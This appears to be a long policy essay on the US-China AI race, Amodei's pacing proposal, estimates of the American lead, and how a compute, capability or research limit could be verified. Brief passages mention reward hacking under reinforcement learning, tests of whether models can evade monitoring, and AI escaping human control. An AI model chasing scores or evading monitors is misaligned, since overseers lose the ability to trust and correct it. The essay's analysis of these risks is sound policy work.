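The strongest warning comes from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who told an audience in September that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger. But Bessent was talking about China pulling away, which is much more than being slightly ahead. If a Chinese lab released the world's best model in March and an American lab beat it in May, China would have led for two months, probably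 without disaster.

Bauschard would ask whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, overcomes the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale and outlasts the next release. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but assumes that China's AI will remain under the state's control.

One of Amodei's reasons for fearing a Chinese lead is that Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks. But if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, there is less to gain from building it first. For this reason, Mark Beall separates the race with China for economic and military supremacy from the race towards superintelligence, which he describes as "humanity against time" in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI. He wants America to win the first race without causing a disaster in the second.

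Bauschard, drawing on a 2025 report by FP Analytics, warns that a very large American lead could provoke Beijing. According to the report, China might respond by moving against Taiwan, attacking American interests or disrupting the American AI effort.

### Who has promoted the idea of a race

Some critics distrust the first step because of who has promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author. It dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon found uses for that fear:

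- In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would put the country behind China.
- Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI three to one. His company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

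These interests are a good reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. Officials have also used the idea of a race to support opposite policies. Biden's used it to justify chip controls, and Trump's use it to argue against regulation. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research groups that the article says shaped Biden's policy.

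In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, disputes the usual argument that the US should deregulate AI because it is racing China. He accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the cause. If he is right, removing rules would do little to restore the lead.

### What each month of the lead buys

The second step is roughly true, although Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat because they would have less to copy. David Sacks told CBS News in September that China "will race ahead" if America pauses all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. A pause is the extreme case, and for pacing, officials need to know how much extra time for safety work they get for each month of lead they give up.

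Suppose American labs run at speed *s*<sub>A</sub> and Chinese labs at *s*<sub>C</sub>, both as multiples of today's speed. To gain *E* extra months before models reach some dangerous level, and still have *m* months of lead in reserve, the United States needs a starting lead of

$$L = E \times \frac{s_C - s_A}{1 - s_A} + m$$

If Chinese labs don't slow down at all, American labs lose a month of lead for every extra month of safety work, whether they slow down slightly for a long time or sharply for a short time. If American labs run at half speed and Chinese labs drop to three quarters, American labs lose only half a month of lead for each extra month.

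Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. With three months in reserve, one extra year would require a lead of 15 months in the first case and nine in the second. The lead is four to eight months by most measurements, though unreleased American models might stretch it to nine or more. Under his own limit, America probably can't get the time he wants by slowing down on its own, unless Chinese labs slow down a lot too. This helps explain why his plan also includes measures to widen the lead.

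The reserve matters because outsiders can test Chinese models only after their release, and American labs would need months to return to full speed. Amodei once gave ChinaTalk another reason not to use up the whole lead. If the two countries were even, he said, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology, and almost nothing would stop them.

A better rule than "no more than the lead" would be to keep slowing as long as each extra month lowers the chance of losing control of AI by more than it raises the chance of a dangerous Chinese lead. This assumes the two outcomes are equally bad. Each month should reduce the first risk less as labs finish the most valuable safety work, and increase the second risk more as the lead gets shorter. The best time to stop slowing is therefore probably before the lead is gone.

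Trump's position makes most sense if *r* is close to zero. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accused people who warn about AI of "bringing up things that won't happen" and said that winning would itself help with the risks. Sacks calls the fear of AI a panic. If they are right, no lead would be large enough to justify slowing down, and better data on China wouldn't change their minds. Much of the apparent disagreement about China is about how dangerous American AI is.

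### A lead that is never large enough

Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that in June, Sacks used his estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead to argue against strict regulation, which he compared to "an FDA for AI". Yet the administration hasn't always acted as if every month counted. In September, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* noted that Trump was open to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and that his administration had held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation. According to NDTV, the main difficulty was that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons need.

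The US government has since restricted the renting of chips abroad, and there may be good reasons for its earlier caution. But an administration willing to risk some of the lead to maintain the supply of rare earths can't object in principle to risking some of it for safety, only to how much is risked.

Trump has acknowledged that some regulation is needed, but Superville and Tang report that he gave no specifics. He said he wanted to keep America ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". That aim includes no measure of how large a lead would be enough.

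Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks there are two ways to win: reach superintelligence first, or make the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He believes Amodei's plan threatens both. For open weights, he worries mostly about the plan's inspections and tests, not the slower pace. A limit on research compute would still let American companies publish the models they already have.

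Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put America further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies imply that a larger lead is always better, and Amodei too wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian concludes that the problem is largely psychological, since benchmarks have shown all along that Chinese models are behind, and this hasn't reassured anyone. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

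Officials can call a six-month lead too short to risk, then say that a two-year lead shows going fast is working. Wanting a longer lead is still reasonable, because it gives more time and nobody knows the present lead exactly. Qian's objection is strongest against people who won't name a figure. Others can at least check a claim that America needs a 15-month lead, with a year for safety work and three months in reserve.

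### The missile gap

American politicians have misjudged a rival's strength before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to predict how many intercontinental missiles it would deploy. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how far their predictions fell. The last figure in the table comes from a later estimate published by the State Department.

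| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers probable by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in operation |
| Later estimate | 4 launchers for the first-generation missile, all at one site |

The United States never had fewer intercontinental missiles deployed than the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles during those years.

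The analysts knew a good deal about the missile because they could monitor its test flights, but they had very little evidence about production. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, drafted a note in early 1961 admitting that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the threat was so important. They reasoned that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles didn't prove there were none, and expected the Soviets to build up quickly because they were able to. But the Soviets had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the error worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

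Better evidence eventually corrected the numbers. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful Corona spy satellite mission, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, but definitive proof came only in late 1961. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records the first positive identification of launch sites in the field. By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain them. The head of Air Force intelligence still insisted there were about 50 launchers, partly because he thought aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a large force.

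Something similar could happen with China. Outsiders can test Chinese models, much as the CIA could monitor test flights, but they have to infer how many chips the labs have and how the labs plan to use them. They may also count what China could build, or what a national plan calls for, as though it already existed.

But the missile gap doesn't show that fears about China are exaggerated. In 1960 many Americans wrongly thought they were falling behind, whereas today most estimates put America ahead, and those estimates could overstate or understate its lead. The same agencies were also about right on Soviet medium-range missiles, as new evidence confirmed in 1961. Satellites could find missile launch sites, but they can't reveal a lab's algorithms or which experiments a data centre is running. A short lead in AI could also matter more than a short lead in missiles did, because AI can help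 to develop better AI.

### The cost of being wrong

Suppose officials believe the lead is nine months when it is really four. They want to keep three months in reserve, so they plan to use the other six for safety work. If Chinese labs don't slow down, American labs end up two months behind. If officials instead believe a nine-month lead is only four, they allow one extra month for safety work when they could have had six.

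If the United States overestimates its lead and slows down, it could expose itself to the dangers of a Chinese lead without making Chinese research any safer. Underestimating the lead could mean releasing or relying on systems that another five months of work would have made safer. It could also encourage both countries to speed up, since a government that thinks it is barely ahead will race harder and its rival will notice.

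Which mistake is worse depends partly on how much of AI research is automated. As long as AI wasn't yet doing most of the research, American labs could probably recover from a small loss of lead because they have more chips. A more capable version of the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, might do permanent damage. Once AI research is largely automated, a lost lead could be just as hard to reverse. This favours short slowdowns, extended only after officials measure the lead again, over a slowdown of fixed length.

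### Preparing before deciding

The Institute for Progress wants policies that would make sense even if its own forecasts are wrong. Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's benchmarks show a steeper trend for its Mythos models than for their predecessors, but Epoch AI's data in August showed no recent acceleration.

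IFP therefore makes 23 recommendations for preparing now, in seven areas: transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification technology, defences against AI-driven attacks, a longer lead over China, and diplomacy. It set five tests for any measure:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It doesn't slow the spread of existing AI more than necessary.
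- It costs little, or is useful anyway, if automated research turns out to be safe.
- It doesn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries.
- It doesn't create a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

For example, Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and the agency could place its own staff inside frontier companies. These measures would help the government understand AI even if AI development never slowed.

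Pacing itself would come later, if at all. CAISI would consult companies and experts to set thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. IFP's examples include models improving faster than a set rate, an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and misaligned models causing a set amount of damage. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would consider incentives for companies to move people and chips from the dangerous research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, researching safety or strengthening society's defences. IFP thinks capabilities might still improve much faster under such a system than they do today.

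People who disagree about the danger could accept the same threshold, because those who share Sacks's view expect AI never to cross it and those who share Amodei's expect AI to cross it soon.

They don't remove the problem of the lead, however, because Chinese labs might carry on when American labs reach a threshold and redirect their effort. IFP proposes widening the lead first. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise America's compute advantage over China from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. Together with measures against distillation, this might extend the lead from about eight months to more than two years in the best case.

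The arithmetic is plausible at IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling. Going from 10 to 100 times as much compute takes 3.3 doublings, which adds about 11 months, and IFP estimates that stopping distillation would add another seven. Adding both to eight months gives 26. But seven months is at the high end of the estimates for distillation, and China would keep the chips it already has, so the compute ratio would take years to change that much. Qian's objection also applies here, although a threshold would at least give officials a reason to act that doesn't depend on the lead.

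Better defences could make a shorter lead sufficient. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a Mythos-level model widely by the end of 2026, which left America about four months to prepare. That date would matter less if American companies had patched more software by then.

Several of the recommendations would also produce better data on China.

| Recommendation | What it could reveal | Main limit |
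|---|---|---|
| 1. American companies publish more about what drives AI progress | How chips, algorithms and distillation each contribute to capability, in Chinese labs too | Voluntary, and only indirectly about China |
| 5. Intelligence agencies collect more on Chinese AI | Labs' research and plans, and how they get around chip controls | Most results would stay secret |
| 12. Intelligence agencies monitor foreign compute | Where large clusters are and how their owners use them | Doesn't show how good a lab's algorithms are |
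| 17. Companies share information about distillation | How much Chinese labs take from American models | Covers only the campaigns that someone detects |
| 18. Chipmakers keep track of their customers | Where American chips end up | Misses Chinese-made chips |
| 22. The two governments discuss shared guidelines | Which risks and limits Beijing takes seriously | Depends on what Beijing will say |

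IFP's recommendations 5 and 12 would help most with the unknowns that could shorten the lead fastest, such as a Chinese lab automating its research or the state pooling the country's chips. Recommendation 5 is for the CIA, the NSA and the FBI to work in one joint organisation that would warn leaders when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. Recommendation 12 is for intelligence agencies to track large stocks of AI chips much as they track nuclear material, using satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, informants and supply-chain records.

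Secret estimates can still mislead the public. The missile estimates were secret, but the CIA found that both defenders and critics of the administration publicly used the estimates' conclusions. In an American debate over pacing, officials could likewise mislead the public by citing a classified figure for the lead without explaining how uncertain it is.

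## What an agreement with China would have to measure and verify

A government can slow its own labs based on a secret estimate, but an agreement with China needs numbers that both governments accept and can check. The numbers needed depend on what the agreement limits. It could limit the total compute used for frontier work, the size of single training runs, the capability of models, the use of AI in AI research, or release dates.

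### Total compute and the baseline problem

To verify a limit on total compute, inspectors would need to count the AI chips that Chinese labs can use. ChinaTalk's spring estimate includes 1.36 million H100-equivalents that China bought legally or made itself, and 452,000 that smugglers probably brought in. Declaring the smuggled chips would mean admitting how Chinese companies got them. If Beijing left them out, the undeclared chips would equal about a third of the declared stock.

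Suppose both countries agree to take a share *c* of their declared chips off frontier work, and China's undeclared chips equal a fraction *u* of its declared ones. Then

$$\text{China's real cut} = \frac{c}{1+u}$$

The table sets *u* at one third and assumes the United States cuts honestly. The last column uses the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute.

| Agreed cut | China's real cut | American lead lost (months) |
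|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 38% | 1 |
| 75% | 56% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 68% | 5.5 |

An agreement with an inaccurate baseline could still deliver a modest cut, but not a drastic one. Even if China took every declared chip off frontier work, the agreement would guarantee a cut of only 75 percent. That figure assumes that smuggled chips add a third to the declared total, which is only the central estimate. Across ChinaTalk's range for smuggling, an agreed cut of 50 percent could mean a real cut of anywhere from 25 to 44 percent.

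Overestimating China's hidden chips could also make the deal unfair. If American negotiators assumed that China had hidden chips equal to a third of its declared stock, they would ask it to cut the declared chips by two thirds, to be sure of halving the total. If there were no hidden chips, China would keep a third of its compute while the United States kept half. The American lead would then grow by about two months, which would give Beijing good reason to refuse the deal.

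Beijing would also have doubts about American chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. A million hidden chips would be a small fraction of the American stock, but more than half of what ChinaTalk counted inside China.

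An agreement would also have to specify which country declares the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rented abroad before the November rule. If no country declares them, a Chinese lab could comply with the agreement in China while continuing restricted work in Malaysia. Cloud companies' customer records could show which of these chips Chinese labs are using. ChinaTalk calls for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers to the government, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

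A limit on growth depends less on the baseline than a cut does. If China could increase its declared chip stock by 50 percent a year and its hidden stock stayed fixed, its true total would grow by less than 50 percent. But the limit works only if inspectors can track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is possible because so few companies make advanced chips, fast memory and lithography machines. However, the companies they list are all outside China, and tracking the output of SMIC and CXMT would require access that only Beijing can grant.

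### The size of training runs

A ceiling on single training runs would not restrict most uses of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set such a ceiling, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This weakens the case for the looser proposals, since a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> would have stopped none of those models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that the strongest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

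Satellites reliably detect sites only down to about the size needed for 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in five to ten months, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. They could pretrain a model on the scale of Kimi K3 in one or two months.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a Chinese training run when the lab publishes the model's parameter count and the amount of training data. For a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, they would need Alibaba to give them those figures.

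To set the ceiling, negotiators also need an estimate of how efficient Chinese methods are. If American algorithms are better, the same ceiling lets American labs build better models, and if American methods leak, that advantage disappears without anyone breaking the agreement. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, negotiators would have to lower a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> to about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after a year to hold capability steady, and each reduction makes it easier to hide a run that breaks the rule.

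### Capability, and the dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting something closer to capability itself. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the token that actually comes next, at each of *N* places in a text, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

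Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is like choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

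Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve. But he objected that perplexity does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

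| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture such gains. He also conceded that labs use different test data, that the measure doesn't correspond to any useful task, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score.

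Kaplan also thinks labs would manipulate the measure once it became a target, and that they would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. They think auditors who read the training code and data would catch manipulation this blatant, but not necessarily subtler tricks.

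They would still welcome the limit as a start. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal those algorithms, so a limit that Chinese labs hadn't accepted might help those labs catch up.

Kaplan prefers a mixture of measures: capability benchmarks for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside labs, and a delay before labs use a new model to build its successor.

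Chinese models would be hard to measure. OpenAI calculated its perplexity scores on internal code, which it would be unlikely to share with Alibaba. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a common test set. Testers could then run open-weight models on it, but they would need each model as it was before reinforcement learning, and a lab may not publish that version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that scores vary with how each developer divides text into tokens. Scoring per character instead of per token would remove some of that variation, but not the effect of different training data.

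Perplexity would probably make Chinese models look weaker than they are, because much of what labs gain from distilling American models comes after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity would therefore give Chinese labs too much room. Benchmarks would probably make the models look stronger than they are, at least if the tests were public, so a limit based on benchmarks would be too strict. Labs now tune their models to score well, but once a limit took effect, a lab near it would want its model to score badly.

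Even with a perfect measure, a common limit would affect the two countries differently. American labs would reach it first and have to wait there, losing their lead as Chinese labs caught up.

### The use of AI in AI research

Limits on automated research would address recursive self-improvement most directly, but they would be the hardest to verify. Negotiators would need to know how much Chinese labs have already automated their research. Alibaba has described a month of automated experiments with Qwen3.8-Max, but outsiders don't know how typical that is. If the agreement froze automation at its present level, a lab that exaggerated its current use would gain room to automate more.

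*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. Small experiments are nearly impossible to find, and about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took less compute than eight H100s provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger cluster. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods.

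Researchers are easier to monitor than experiments, because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. But once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only chips and a good enough model, and it may involve no people who could report it.

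Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted research doesn't explain. In China this would produce false alarms, since a sudden improvement might come from distilling an American model.

### Release dates

An agreement might require labs to wait, say, six months between finishing a model and releasing it. Anyone can see the release date, but only the lab knows when it finished the model, so it could shorten its wait by reporting an earlier date. Because American labs already hold back their strongest models, the rule might delay their releases only a little but delay Chinese labs' releases by nearly the full six months.

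A lab could also hide a breach by privately giving the model to a ministry or an army. An early open-weight release would be obvious but irreversible.

### How ready the verification methods are

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | The baseline, and who holds each chip | Public research has traced the owners of about 78 percent of chips | Smuggled chips |
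| Data-centre inspections | Which chips are on site | Usable now, but intrusive | Undeclared sites |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Power data | Large, steady electricity use | Needs utilities' cooperation | Private generation |
| Workload checks | What declared chips are doing | Research stage | Undeclared chips |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents chips abroad | American rule proposed in 2024 | Intermediaries |
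| Embedded evaluators | Research methods and unreleased models | Anthropic has agreed to them | No Chinese equivalent |

**Inspections.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but that more demanding audits, with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, aren't yet feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to make sure nobody builds hidden rooms.

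Some newer methods would be less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, but classifies this method as novel, while on-site inspection is established.

**Satellites and power.** A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that identifies data centres from satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an undetected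 site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of a reactor on a large aircraft carrier. A government could therefore power a secret site without using the public grid. The paper also estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If satellites still can't reliably find sites below 10 megawatts three years from now, a site just under that limit could hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s, up from 10,000 today.

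*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded, timestamped fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. This could reveal a banned training run on declared chips without exposing a lab's secrets, but it can't find undeclared chips.

The closest precedent for embedded evaluators is in nuclear power. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government. The US and China would each want a way to check the other's inspectors, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that problem for later research.

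### Who would do the checking

Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so no Chinese agency could enforce an agreement that the country's leaders had decided to break. Local governments might also protect labs that bring them growth and prestige. During the anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. Central inspectors could probably stop a province from shielding a lab, but only foreign or international inspectors could reassure the US government that China's leaders were complying. China already allows international inspections by the IAEA in its civilian nuclear industry.

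Moscow resisted on-site inspection for much of the Cold War, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts, and the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing their trade secrets. American AI labs, which already accuse Chinese companies of stealing from them, might object to Chinese inspectors for the same reason.

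*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, copies language from Cold War arms control treaties. Each side would use its own satellites and intelligence, and promise not to interfere with the other's. This would be enough to check whether sites as large as Horinger existed, but not what their chips were doing.

### Whether pacing would preserve the American lead

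Most Chinese officials and scholars who have spoken publicly about pacing reject it, and state media portray the American proposals as self-serving. MTS Live notes that Chinese leaders have also publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI.

Their suspicion that pacing would keep America ahead is justified for some kinds of limit. If both countries halved their compute, a 16 to 1 American advantage would not change, and neither would the 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress derives from it. If both instead accepted a ceiling at China's present level, the American advantage in compute would disappear. Beijing would therefore have reason to prefer equal ceilings, and Washington equal percentage cuts. As a compromise, the United States might halve its frontier compute while China froze its own. The ratio would then fall to 8 to 1, which by the same conversion gives a lead of about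 ten months.

Amodei's plan asks Beijing to negotiate while America tightens its chip controls. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after labelling it authoritarian and a grave danger. Falcucci would start from what both countries stand to lose, as in the Cold War arms limitation talks. The letter's main evidence is a study of public opinion, which may not apply to leaders negotiating in private. But export controls are a material grievance that softer language wouldn't remove.

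### What governments have agreed so far

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". An incident channel doesn't require a baseline or inspectors, and each side can use it without revealing how many chips it has. It could give each government some evidence of how openly the other reports bad news.

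Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) recounts that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute, training or capability, so there is nothing yet for inspectors to verify.

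On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI (Prime Minister's Office, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI"). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could commit both countries without a treaty between them.

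The proposal sets no limit on the pace of AI development, but disclosure and independent checks could provide some of the missing baseline. If governments required labs to declare their large data centres and let outsiders test their models before release, negotiators would know much more when they discussed a cut. China already requires security assessments and outside testing for some AI services, so it could accept a weak version of independent checks without changing much. Letting foreigners take part in the checks would be a much bigger concession.
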